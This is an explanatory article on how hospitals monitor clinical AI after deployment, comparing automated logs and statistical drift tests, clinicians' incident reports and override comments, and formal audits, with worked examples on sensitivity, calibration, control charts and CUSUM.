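# Monitoring clinical AI after deployment: logs, clinicians' reports and audits

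## The three sources of evidence on a clinical AI system in use

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians care for patients. Monitoring after deployment means finding out how this software behaves once it handles real cases in a hospital. The evidence comes from three sources: logs that the software writes automatically, clinicians' reports of what they notice, and audits, which are formal checks of sampled cases. People who work on monitoring disagree about how much to rely on each source, partly because the three capture different things.

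### What counts as clinical AI

Image-reading tools search X-rays, CT scans and mammograms for signs of disease, or measure organs and lesions. Risk scores and alerts use the electronic health record to estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate, develop sepsis or return after discharge. Note-writing tools, often called AI scribes, draft the record of a consultation, and chat tools answer questions in free text.

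*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US acute care hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 79% reported some evaluation or monitoring after implementation, but only 58% did this for all or most of their models. The hospitals reported these figures themselves in a survey with a 51% response rate, and a "yes" could mean anything from a monthly audit to a quick look at a dashboard. Manufacturers seem to plan for less monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after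 deployment.

### Why testing before use does not settle the matter

Regulators and hospitals mostly judge a system on past cases. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring AI devices in real use, the FDA accepts that retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks help establish a baseline but says they are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments".

One reason is that patients differ between hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, whose risk estimates may be too low in a hospital where 20% do. Patients also differ within a single hospital. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, a chest X-ray tool using the same threshold (the score above which it raises a flag) for all patients flagged 18% of outpatients' films and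 34% of inpatients'. Much of that gap is probably correct, because inpatients are sicker, but it makes the outpatient flag rate a poor guide to the inpatient rate.

Scanners change as well. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists for UK hospital departments, describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography machines tripled the AI's recall rate, the share of women it flagged for further tests. The AI flagged nearly half of all studies until staff recalibrated its threshold. At the Mayo Clinic, a tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain began failing often on new photon-counting CT scanners. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, traced the failures to the larger images and thinner slices that these scanners often produce. The developers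 had used data only from the older type of scanner.

Software updates are a third cause. The Royal College's guidance describes a lung-nodule tool whose old and new versions found different numbers of nodules in 80% of the scans that both had analysed. In about 20% of patients, the measured size differed enough to change follow-up. The College does not name the hospital or give the number of scans, so the case shows that an update can matter but not how often. Text-producing tools have more parts that can be updated. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) lists the model, its instructions, the tools it can call and the record templates it reads. Some updates help. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that after a model update to an AI scribe in the rheumatology department at the University of California, San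 Francisco (UCSF), drafts became more concise and clinicians less often had to restructure them or delete irrelevant material.

As clinicians gain experience with a tool, they change their prompts and what they expect of it. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) treats this process as continuing well past the first weeks of learning. A test that uses prompts from the launch month therefore gradually stops resembling actual use.

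Decline is not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found degradation over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade. Some changes also leave a system's underlying ability intact. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at two London screening services in 2023 in shadow mode (on live cases, with its output hidden from clinicians). They had set its threshold on data from 2016. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, against 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The system still separated cancers from normal films as well as before, but the threshold no longer suited the images it received, and the team reset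 it after about two weeks.

### Logs, observer reports and audits

A log is a record that software writes automatically. On PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI inside hospitals, the log records the inputs, outputs, timestamps, model version and clinician interaction for every prediction, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). It does not record the patient's true condition. Cook and colleagues, who look after 17 in-house algorithms that run more than 10,000 times a week in total, class any run that finishes and produces output as a technical success, even if the algorithm has marked the wrong region. They usually learn of such errors when someone files a ticket. Run counts also overstate use, because routing rules send scans to an algorithm whether or not anyone looks at the result.

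An observer report is anything a clinician communicates about the system's behaviour, such as an incident report, a comment typed when overriding an alert, a feedback click or a call to the help desk. Although software stores the feedback click, it counts as an observer report because it records a clinician's judgement. The time at which the clinician opened the result is log data.

An audit is a structured, periodic check of sampled cases against a reference standard, which is the best available judgement of the truth in each case. The Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes auditing from evaluation and monitoring. Evaluation checks, before or at deployment, that the device performs as expected. Monitoring is the continuous or routine observation of operational and safety indicators to detect change over time. The College also uses the word more broadly, in the term "post-deployment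 monitoring", for the whole effort, including audits.

A hospital needs to know more than whether an AI system is accurate. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Stanford Health Care's framework for monitoring both traditional and generative AI. The framework covers system integrity (whether the software runs and its connections work), performance, and impact (whether the system still benefits clinicians and patients). Logs can provide much of the evidence on integrity. To assess performance, someone has to establish the truth in at least some cases, and to assess impact, someone has to find out what people did with the output.

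### Measuring accuracy: an invented example

Suppose a hospital uses AI to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung. The detector reads 10,000 chest radiographs and flags 400, of which reviewers confirm 320. Nobody yet knows how many cases the detector missed among the other 9,600 radiographs.

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. Here it is 320 / 400, or 80%, and the remaining 80 flags are false alarms.

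Sensitivity is the share of all real pneumothoraces that the detector flags. Write *m* for the number it missed:

sensitivity = 320 / (320 + *m*)

The hospital cannot compute this, because *m* is the number of pneumothoraces among the 9,600 unflagged films, which nobody has checked. Two other measures also depend on *m*, though much less. Specificity is the share of films without a pneumothorax that the detector correctly leaves unflagged, (9,600 − *m*) / (9,680 − *m*). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged films that show no pneumothorax, (9,600 − *m*) / 9,600.

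| Missed cases (*m*) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 40 | 89% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 160 | 67% | 99.2% | 98.3% |
| 320 | 50% | 99.1% | 96.7% |

All four rows fit what the hospital has seen so far. A detector that finds every case and one that misses half would produce the same 400 flags, the same 80% and almost the same specificity. Checking more flagged films would not show which detector the hospital has, so somebody has to look at unflagged ones. One way, which *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests, is to have radiologists read a random selection of the films that AI called normal. This is slow, because with 40 missed cases a reader would come across one in about every 240 films.

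A high negative predictive value can be misleading when the condition is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency-department sample in which 4 of 346 chest films showed a pneumothorax and the AI found three of them. Its negative predictive value was 99.7%, but its sensitivity was 75%. A device that never flagged anything would have had a negative predictive value of 98.8%, because 342 of the 346 films showed no pneumothorax.

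Sensitivity and specificity also trade off through the threshold. With a lower threshold, a detector flags more films, so it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, the developer's threshold for pneumothorax gave a sensitivity of 76% among inpatients. A lower threshold raised it to 96%, with a specificity of only 71%. The gain in sensitivity was in the expected direction, but the sample was small and the gain was not statistically significant.

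### What the output is compared with

All these figures depend on the reference standard. The Royal College prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome, and accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging when those are unavailable. Each output is scored against a label, the recorded answer for that case, which can be wrong. If a radiologist reports "no pneumothorax" and a CT scan an hour later shows one, a hospital that takes its labels from reports will count the AI's correct flag as a false alarm.

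In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective data on 115,973 women, the AI's measured sensitivity depended heavily on which cancers they counted. The same AI had a sensitivity of 91% when they counted only the cancers that screening had found, but 54% when they added those that came to light between screening rounds or at the next round.

Pneumothorax detectors show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less clear. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 23 studies that found a pooled sensitivity of 87% and specificity of 95%. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* used CT to check one product on films of patients lying on their backs, and found a sensitivity of 61% overall (97% for large pneumothoraces and 45% for small ones). Films taken lying down are harder to read, so the stricter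 standard of CT explains only part of the gap in sensitivity, and these two figures don't show how large a part.

### Calibration and drift

A risk score should also be checked for calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 80%, about 80% should go on to have the event. A model can rank patients correctly and still be badly calibrated. Guan and colleagues describe research on seven models of acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well over nine years, while their predicted risks drifted away from the actual risks. When this happens, a rule such as "call the doctor above 20%" triggers too often or too rarely.

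Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs (*X*), in the true answers (*Y*) or in the relation between them. Guan and colleagues distinguish a change in P(*X*), as when a model built on elderly patients is used on younger ones; a change in P(*Y*), as when an outbreak makes a disease more common; and a change in P(*Y* | *X*), as when new guidelines assign a different diagnosis to the same findings. Statistical tests can check for some of these changes without labels. A vendor's update, by contrast, changes the model itself.

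Drift in the patient population can lower a detector's positive predictive value even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose pneumothorax becomes a tenth as common among the patients in the invented example, while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Out of 10,000 films, the detector would then flag about 32 with pneumothorax and 83 without it, and its positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 28%.

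These measures suit image readers and risk scores but fit note-writing and chat tools badly, because a draft note has no single right answer and may be accurate but incomplete. A hospital must therefore decide what counts as an error before it can measure its scribe's error rate. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) thinks that standard metrics do not transfer cleanly to such tools and that best practice is still developing. The Royal College leaves large language model tools out of its guidance.

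### What each source can show

| Source | Records directly | Can only suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Log | What went in, what came out, when, from which version, and what users clicked (10,000 films read, 400 flagged) | Whether the output was right, and whether anyone relied on it |
| Observer report | That a clinician thought something was wrong in a particular case, and often why | How common the fault is, and what happened in cases where nobody noticed one |
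| Audit | How often the sampled outputs agreed with the reference standard (320 of 400 flags) | Performance in cases outside the sample and since the last audit |

Those who favour statistical monitoring of logs start from the weakness of the alternatives. Dolin and colleagues call existing practice "manual, sporadic, and reactive" and want formal hypothesis tests that need few labels. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* makes much the same complaint about informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse-event reports. The Royal College asks departments to audit outputs against a reference standard wherever possible, and adds that surveys and user feedback can give early warning of problems that a formal audit has not detected. The disagreement turns on a handful of questions:

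- Can anyone measure accuracy once the system changes care? If a sepsis alert prompts early antibiotics and the patient stays well, the alert may look like a false alarm.
- Do clinicians notice the system's errors, and do they report the ones they notice?
- Are the logs complete and accurate enough to trust?
- When a log and a clinician's report conflict, who decides, and on what evidence?
- Should the hospital do this work, or the manufacturer, which in the UK has a legal duty of surveillance, or a central body?

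## The case for automated logs and statistical monitoring

People who favour automated monitoring base their case on the completeness of logs. A risk score that runs 500 times a day leaves 500 log entries, whether or not anyone was paying attention. These include the many cases in which nothing seemed to happen, which a hospital must count to work out how often problems occur. Twelve complaints about false alarms in a month suggest a more serious problem if the system raised 50 alerts than if it raised 5,000, and a hospital can't tell from the complaints alone how many alerts there were.

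Speed is the other argument for automated monitoring. Dolin and colleagues argue that by the time clinicians detect a decline, "significant harm may have already occurred". The averages that clinicians look at can also hide a decline confined to one group of patients. Software can check each group's records in the log every night, before anybody suspects a fault.

### What one prediction leaves in the log

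Take an invented hospital where software scores 500 inpatients each morning for their risk of deteriorating and alerts the ward when the risk exceeds 20%. One patient's entry might look like this:

| Step | What the log records | Entry for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The values the model used, and their times | Heart rate 118 at 07:40; lactate missing |
| Run | Model version, start time, duration, errors | Version 3.2, 08:00:04, 0.3 seconds, no error |
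| Output | Score, threshold and result | Risk 27%, threshold 20%, alert sent |
| Delivery | Where and when the result appeared | Ward nurse's screen, 08:01 |
| User action | What the clinician clicked, and when | Opened 08:09, dismissed 08:10 |

The run data show whether the software is working, the inputs show whether the patients or their measurements have changed, and the outputs show whether the alert rate has changed. The hospital can measure accuracy only after it attaches an outcome from the patient's record, such as a transfer to intensive care the next day.

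A useful log also records runs that produced no result. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* reports that three models that read coronary angiograms at the Montreal Heart Institute completed 515 of 607 jobs in June and July 2026. For each of the 92 failures, the platform recorded that the study contained no diagnostic coronary angiogram, so staff could rule out a fault in the models.

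Which cases a log includes depends on what triggers the software. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes Stanford's technical framework for running in-house models inside the electronic record, and demonstrates it with 12 models that ran when a clinician clicked a particular button. Such a log includes every click but has no entry for a patient if nobody clicked. The Stanford team ran all 12 models silently, which gives a hospital a record of normal behaviour before the output can influence anyone. Some log entries are also incomplete or inaccurate, which weakens the case for relying on them.

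### Checking that the system runs

The Stanford Health Care framework that Keyes and colleagues describe has three parts: system integrity, performance and impact. Integrity covers uptime, runtime errors and the side effects of changes elsewhere in the hospital's IT. Each monitoring plan specifies which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act if a metric changes and what they should do. Keyes and colleagues want the results to inform decisions about whether to update, modify or retire a system.

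Cook and colleagues began systematic monitoring in the Mayo Clinic's radiology programme in spring 2024. Before that, they often learned from radiologists that results had gone missing. Now software emails IT staff about failed runs and high memory use. Each week the team reviews run counts, failures and the properties of incoming images, and once a year it reviews each algorithm in full, including its users' comments.

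Counts of how often each algorithm ran were enough alone to reveal two silent failures, in which images had stopped reaching the algorithm. The weekly count for an algorithm that maps nerve fibres on MRI fell to zero because somebody had changed the text description of the scan series, which the routing rules depended on. An algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy stopped running after a change in technical architecture, and the team retired it when its clinical sponsor pointed out that another model was already available.

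Counting runs reveals a fault sooner when an algorithm runs often. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week, so a week with none is a clear sign of a fault. Another Mayo algorithm averages three runs a week. If its runs arrive independently, a week with none happens by chance about once in 20 weeks, and the team would need two or three in a row to be confident that something had broken.

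Gradual faults are harder to find. Failures of the tool that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain rose through much of 2024, but their running average stayed below 5%. Imaging specialists filed tickets, but each case looked unique. The team found the connection with the new photon-counting scanners only when it pooled the data for the annual review. In the meantime, specialists who had to outline the arteries from scratch took a median of 44 minutes, compared with 19 when the tool worked.

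### One test for changed data, another for worse performance

Mayo's software also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or an image setting leaves its previous range. Changes in the overall mix of patients or images are less obvious, so Dolin and colleagues want formal hypothesis tests for them. Such a test assumes that nothing has changed and rejects that assumption only if it would make the observed data improbable. The hospital decides in advance how often it will accept a false alarm.

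Their first test concerns the data. Write *p*₀ for the distribution of patient characteristics before deployment and *p*₁ for the distribution now:

H₀: *p*₀ = *p*₁  against  H₁: *p*₀ ≠ *p*₁

This test needs no labels. For a single variable such as age, one option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Mayo also uses. It compares the share of patients at or below each age in the two periods and takes the largest difference. With 15,000 patients in each of two months, a difference of 1.6 percentage points is enough to reject H₀ at the 5% level, so in a busy hospital a statistically significant change may be much too small to matter to anyone's care.

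The second test concerns performance. Write *M*₀ and *M*₁ for accuracy, or another chosen measure, before deployment and now, and τ for the largest drop that the hospital will tolerate:

H₀: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ  against  H₁: *M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

A variant tests whether *M*₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum, without comparing it with past performance, which suits a regulator's requirement better. Both versions require the hospital to define an unacceptable decline before it looks at the results.

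They also need labels, often many. Suppose a detector's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a 5% false-alarm rate. With τ = 0, the hospital needs about 155 confirmed cases of disease from each period. With τ = 5 percentage points, it needs about 620, because it must distinguish a ten-point fall from a five-point one.

Neither test is good at detecting errors that move from one group of patients to another. To detect these, Dolin and colleagues mark each labelled prediction as correct (*Z* = 1) or wrong (*Z* = 0) and compare the joint distribution of patient characteristics and *Z* across the two periods. If the model gets better on young patients and worse on old ones, this test can detect the change even if average accuracy stays the same. It can also reject H₀ when only the mix of patients has changed, so somebody still has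 to find the cause.

Dolin and colleagues considered three alternatives. A model that keeps retraining itself adapts quickly, but it needs frequent labels and leaves no fixed version to examine when something goes wrong. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change occurred but relies on prior probabilities that hospitals rarely have. Conformal prediction, which attaches a set of plausible answers to each case, tends to detect a problem only after those sets have grown. They also criticise conformal methods for assuming that the order of cases doesn't matter, since hospital data are correlated over time and between patients treated alike. Their own tests have much the same weakness, because they assume that cases within each period are independent.

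### Control charts, detection delay and false alarms

A control chart checks each day's count, whereas a test that compares two periods can't be run until the second period ends. In the invented hospital, 4% of the 500 patients normally trigger an alert, an average of 20 alerts a day. The daily count varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 4.4. The usual limits are three standard deviations above and below the average, at about 7 and 33, so a count of 6 or fewer, or 34 or more, raises an alarm.

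Suppose a laboratory feed breaks, the lactate field arrives empty and the number of alerts halves to about 10 a day, which is still within the limits. On any one day, there is about a 13% chance that the count drops to 6 or below and triggers an alarm. The detection delay therefore averages nearly eight days, and there is a 38% chance that the fault lasts a full week without an alarm. By the time the alarm comes, the ward has missed about 80 alerts on average.

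A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations instead of judging each day separately. To watch for a fall from 20 to 10, the hospital can take the midpoint, 15, and update a running total *S* from each day's count *x*:

*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* yesterday + 15 − *x*)

On a normal day the count usually exceeds 15 and *S* stays at or near zero. After the fault, *S* grows by about 5 a day. If the first three counts are 12, 9 and 11, *S* goes to 3, then 9, then 13. With an alarm limit of 10, the chart signals on the third day, although every count was within the daily chart's limits.

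| Chart | Alarm when | Average delay after alerts halve | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily control chart | Count is 6 or fewer, or 34 or more | 7.8 days | About 14 months |
| CUSUM, limit 10 | *S* reaches 10 | 2.6 days | About 5 years |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | *S* reaches 5 | 1.5 days | About 11 weeks |

The comparison makes the CUSUM look somewhat better than it is, because the CUSUM detects only falls, while about nine in ten of the daily chart's false alarms come from its upper limit. With only its lower limit, the daily chart would raise a false alarm about every 13 years. Lowering the CUSUM's limit from 10 to 5 detects a fall a day sooner but makes false alarms more than 20 times as frequent.

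Those figures are for one chart. A hospital that ran 100 independent CUSUMs with a limit of 10, one for each ward, age group or input, would get a false alarm about every 19 days. Dolin and colleagues recommend procedures that control the proportion of alarms that are false across many simultaneous tests.

Smaller faults take longer to detect. If the broken field cut alerts by only a fifth, to 16 a day, the daily chart would take about nine months on average to detect the drop, and the CUSUM with a limit of 10 would take roughly one month. All these figures assume that patients trigger alerts independently at a constant underlying rate. Real counts vary more, partly because of weekends and winter, so a hospital has to adjust for these patterns or widen the limits and accept a longer delay.

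### Monitoring chest X-ray AI without labels

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a trial of a more elaborate CUSUM on two commercial chest X-ray products. The trial simulated deployment at two NHS trusts by running the products on 898 old films at one and 564 at the other. The results for inputs and outputs come from the first trust only, because the platform had deleted the second trust's monitoring data before the team extracted them.

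The charts adjust for changes in the mix of patients. For each finding, a statistical model first estimates the probability *p* that the AI will report it, given the patient's age and sex. To watch for a doubling of the odds, the chart then adds ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) if the AI reports the finding and subtracts ln(1 + *p*) if it doesn't. A reported finding therefore counts for more when the AI was less likely to report it. When *p* is 5%, a reported finding adds 0.64 and an unreported one subtracts 0.05. When *p* is 30%, the figures are 0.43 and 0.26.

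The team simulated 5,000 series in which nothing changed and set the alarm limits so that about 5% of them would raise a false alarm. Four of the 40 real charts crossed their limits. One product reported more diffuse upper airspace opacity than expected, and less aortic arch calcification and unfolded aorta. The other reported more mediastinal masses than expected. These may not be real changes, because 40 charts with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two false alarms on average, and the team did not correct for the number of charts.

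To monitor inputs, the team turned each film into a set of numbers and flagged those that lay far from the rest. The method flagged 78 of the 898 films. About 90% of those had a real quality problem, most often poor positioning of the patient, so the flags were useful for finding films that staff could have retaken. The count of 78 is little help in detecting drift, because the cut-off was just above the 90th percentile of the same films, and such a rule flags close to a tenth of almost any collection.

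FAMOS also tracked how often four readers at each trust accepted the AI's output. Acceptance didn't rise at the first trust. At the second, the fitted rate rose from about 70% to just over 80% across ten sessions. That could mean readers were relying on the AI too much or that they had learned when to trust it, but the study had no reference standard to tell which.

### Five years of veterans' risk scores

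Once outcomes are known, a hospital can measure accuracy and calibration directly, although treatment that follows an alert may have changed the outcome. The largest example comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which scores more than 5 million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for 7.2 million veterans, using one score per veteran each December from 2016 to 2020, and compared them with outcomes by the following March. They counted a veteran as flagged if the score was in the top tenth.

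| Measure | Scores from 2016 | Scores from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans admitted or dead within 90 days | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Veterans flagged | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Sensitivity | 48% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

A hospital monitoring overall accuracy would not have detected the change, because true negatives rose by as much as true positives fell. A control chart of the number of flags would also have stayed flat, because the threshold was set to flag the top tenth of patients each year. Yet the fall in positive predictive value corresponded to about 18,300 extra false positives. The score also ranked patients as well as before but became miscalibrated for those at the highest risk, the group that staff were most likely to act on.

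Kolla and colleagues call this performance drift, and it mattered to the agency, which uses the flagged group to judge how well it provides palliative care. The drift is weaker evidence that the algorithm itself got worse, because most of the change came from the outcome becoming rarer during the pandemic. If sensitivity and the flag rate stay at their 2016 levels and only the share of veterans with the outcome falls to its 2020 level, positive predictive value drops to about 14.4%, almost the whole decline. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any measure between the 2016 and 2018 scores.

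The study also shows that the time needed to observe an outcome limits how quickly a chart can raise an alarm. If the outcome takes 90 days to observe, even a good chart can't raise an alarm in the first week.

### Using other models in place of labels

Radiology researchers at Stanford have tried to avoid the wait by comparing a commercial product's output with that of other AI models. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model runs five models on the same scan as the product and counts how many agree with it. This requires neither access to the product's internal workings nor the true answer for that scan. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) used it to monitor an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding inside the skull, testing it on 2,919 head CT studies.

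| | Detector correct | Detector wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the detector on 454 of its 592 errors, or 77%. But if radiologists rechecked every scan with such a disagreement, they would review 1,302 scans, including 848 that the detector had read correctly. The team therefore set stricter rules. The monitor lowered confidence in a reported bleed only if two or fewer of the five models agreed, and in a report of no bleed only if all five disagreed.

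The value of these warnings depends on how common bleeding is. Fang and colleagues compared the rate of false alarms with the possible gain in accuracy if radiologists correct the errors they are warned about. Where 5% of patients have a bleed, warnings about positive results could improve accuracy by a relative 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. Warnings about negative results could improve it by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%. This gain is small because most scans in such a setting are negative and the detector is already right about nearly all of them.

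The 138 cases in the table's upper right corner are the most worrying because all six models were wrong and their agreement made the wrong answer look safe. Most of these cases involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like blood. The method also needs labels earlier, since the team trained the five models on up to 18,370 labelled scans. Language models may make such labels cheaper by extracting them from radiology reports. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), adds that the monitor performed unequally across gender, age and racial groups. It suggests that hospitals could use the monitor to detect performance degradation as well as to judge single scans. The 2025 study proposed doing this by tracking agreement over weeks or months, but tested only the case-by-case use.

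### When inputs shift and accuracy doesn't, and the reverse

Most of these methods measure something other than accuracy, on the assumption that it changes when accuracy does. Critics object that either can change without the other.

The veterans' data illustrate the first direction. Nineteen inputs, including office visits, telehealth use and blood tests, shifted markedly, most of them during the pandemic. The algorithm's sensitivity and ability to rank patients barely changed. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm without the shifted inputs, the drift was as large as before. An input alarm would have detected real shifts but led the agency to the wrong remedy.

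The opposite case is worse for the advocates. Suppose the invented hospital's score predicts sepsis, and the hospital adopts a stricter definition of sepsis. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same measurements, the model gives them the same scores and the alert rate stays at 4%, but fewer of the alerts are now correct. P(*Y* | *X*) has changed while P(*X*) has not. A test that uses only the model's inputs and outputs will raise an alarm exactly as often as it does when nothing is wrong. Testing more patients won't help, because the change doesn't affect the data that the test uses.

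Dolin and colleagues accept this. Their test on inputs assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same, an assumption they call "typically unverifiable in practice" without a separate test. They therefore use this test to detect a change in the data and a second test, with labels, to determine whether the change matters. That answers the first half of the objection well, because a shift in inputs is then a reason to collect labels, not proof that the model is performing worse.

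It answers the second half only if the hospital also collects labels when nothing seems wrong. Dolin and colleagues present the performance test as following a detected change, but a hospital that waited for its input chart to show a change would never notice the new definition of sepsis, so it needs a small, steady supply of labelled cases. Dolin and colleagues suggest ways to limit the number, such as labelling the cases about which the model is least certain or replacing a slow outcome with a quicker one (readmission within 30 days instead of 90). These substitutes can become less reliable over time.

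Kolla and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure should depend on what staff do with the score. If a flag leads to an intervention that would be wasted on false positives, the chart should show positive predictive value. Sensitivity matters more when staff use the score to decide who gets a palliative care visit, because a missed patient doesn't get one.

Automated monitoring is harder for tools that write text. Dolin and colleagues exclude them, noting that the same input can produce different outputs and that a model can invent content. An AI scribe, for example, has no alert rate to track. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes that hospitals monitor each underlying language model by its capabilities, such as summarising, and use a second model to grade the outputs where labels and validated measures are scarce. It acknowledges that nobody has yet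 identified all the capabilities that need monitoring, and it predicts that very high-risk uses will still need human oversight and task-specific checks.

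## The case for reports from clinicians

People who favour clinicians' reports think that, for most clinical AI, clinicians can recognise kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure, because they see the patient, the workflow and the consequences of an error. An AI scribe, for example, has no alert rate to chart, but the doctor who checks its draft was in the room and can spot a symptom in it that the patient never mentioned.

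In *Physician-Centered Monitoring of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Siontis, Ren and colleagues (2026) call physicians "uniquely positioned" to detect subtle performance problems and failures that depend on context. They would keep automated monitoring, and their framework includes data checks, performance metrics and dashboards. Their article is a commentary without data, so evidence for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

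In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, an emergency department uses AI to move abnormal head CT scans to the top of the radiologist's reading list. A child's scan shows a bleed but waits for several hours, because the tool is not approved for children and doesn't prioritise their scans. The radiographer notices the bleed but assumes that the AI will flag it. A log would show no malfunction, because the software worked as intended, but the radiologist who eventually opens the scan can see that something went badly wrong. The department then keeps the AI for adults and moves every child's head CT to the top of the list.

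### What each channel captures

Clinicians' observations reach a hospital in several ways, and each suits a different kind of problem.

| Channel | What it captures well | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Harm or a near miss, with an account of how it happened | Small faults that don't seem worth a form |
| Override comment | Why a clinician rejected one alert, written at that moment | Alerts that should have appeared and didn't |
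| Agree-or-disagree button | A quick verdict on one output, which is easy to count | The reason for the verdict |
| Help-desk call | Faults that interrupt work, such as missing results or alerts on the wrong patients | Output that looks normal but is wrong |
| Safety huddle (a short daily meeting of ward staff) | Concerns that several people share, and the workarounds they have adopted | Details of individual cases, unless someone writes them down |
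| Survey | Views on workload, usefulness and trust, including those of people who never file a report | Specific errors, which people forget |

Override forms often combine a menu of reasons with a box for free text, and the menu can be uninformative. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that the most common menu choice in two Saudi hospitals, selected for 43% of overridden alerts, was "physician approved override", which doesn't indicate whether the alert was right.

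Free-text comments can be more useful than menu choices. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about treating high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The most common menu choices were promises to do something later, such as repeating the measurement. In the comments, doctors wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, that another physician was responsible, that they disagreed with the recommendation or that the alert disrupted their work. A hospital would respond differently to each of these reasons.

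The drawback is that clinicians write few comments. The kidney alert appeared 1,243 times and drew 98 comments, or about one for every 13 alerts. Staff at the Saudi hospitals entered text for fewer than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless strings such as "CCCC".

### One report's route from the ward to the regulator

Suppose the pneumothorax detector in the invented hospital fails to flag an X-ray, and two hours later a ward doctor sees a collapsed lung on it. If the hospital is in the UK and follows the Royal College's guidance, she first reports the miss in the hospital's own incident-reporting system, such as Datix. Her report identifies the patient and describes the consequence, a two-hour delay in treatment.

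The radiology department checks the log entry to see whether the detector read the film and missed the pneumothorax, or never received the film. These faults need different repairs, and the doctor on the ward could not have told which had occurred. The College also wants departments to discuss AI errors at their events and learning meetings, where other radiologists may recognise the problem.

The hospital then reports the case to the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), through the Yellow Card scheme. The College defines an adverse incident as any event that injured or nearly injured someone, or affected the diagnosis or treatment they could receive, so the doctor doesn't need to prove that the delay caused lasting harm. The College wants hospitals to report such incidents whether or not the manufacturer is involved.

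The hospital also contacts the manufacturer, which may have to recalibrate, retrain or upgrade the model. The College suggests that departments ask suppliers how they investigate missed findings and whether they will provide technical details for the MHRA, such as the software version and error logs. Manufacturers can send the MHRA follow-up reports through a separate online system. Departments can also ask whether suppliers collect incidents from all their sites and inform their customers. A manufacturer that receives reports of the same kind of miss from several hospitals can notice a pattern that a single ward could not.

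### How hospitals found 68 faulty alerts

Most of the evidence on clinicians' reports comes from rule-based alerts, the forerunners of today's systems. These alerts follow rules written by people, such as "if the patient takes digoxin and potassium is below 3.0, warn the doctor". Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, described four alerts that went wrong at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One, which reminded doctors to check thyroid function in patients on the heart drug amiodarone, stopped working when the drug's identifier changed in another system. In the team's survey, 93% of the chief medical information officers who responded had experienced at least one malfunction.

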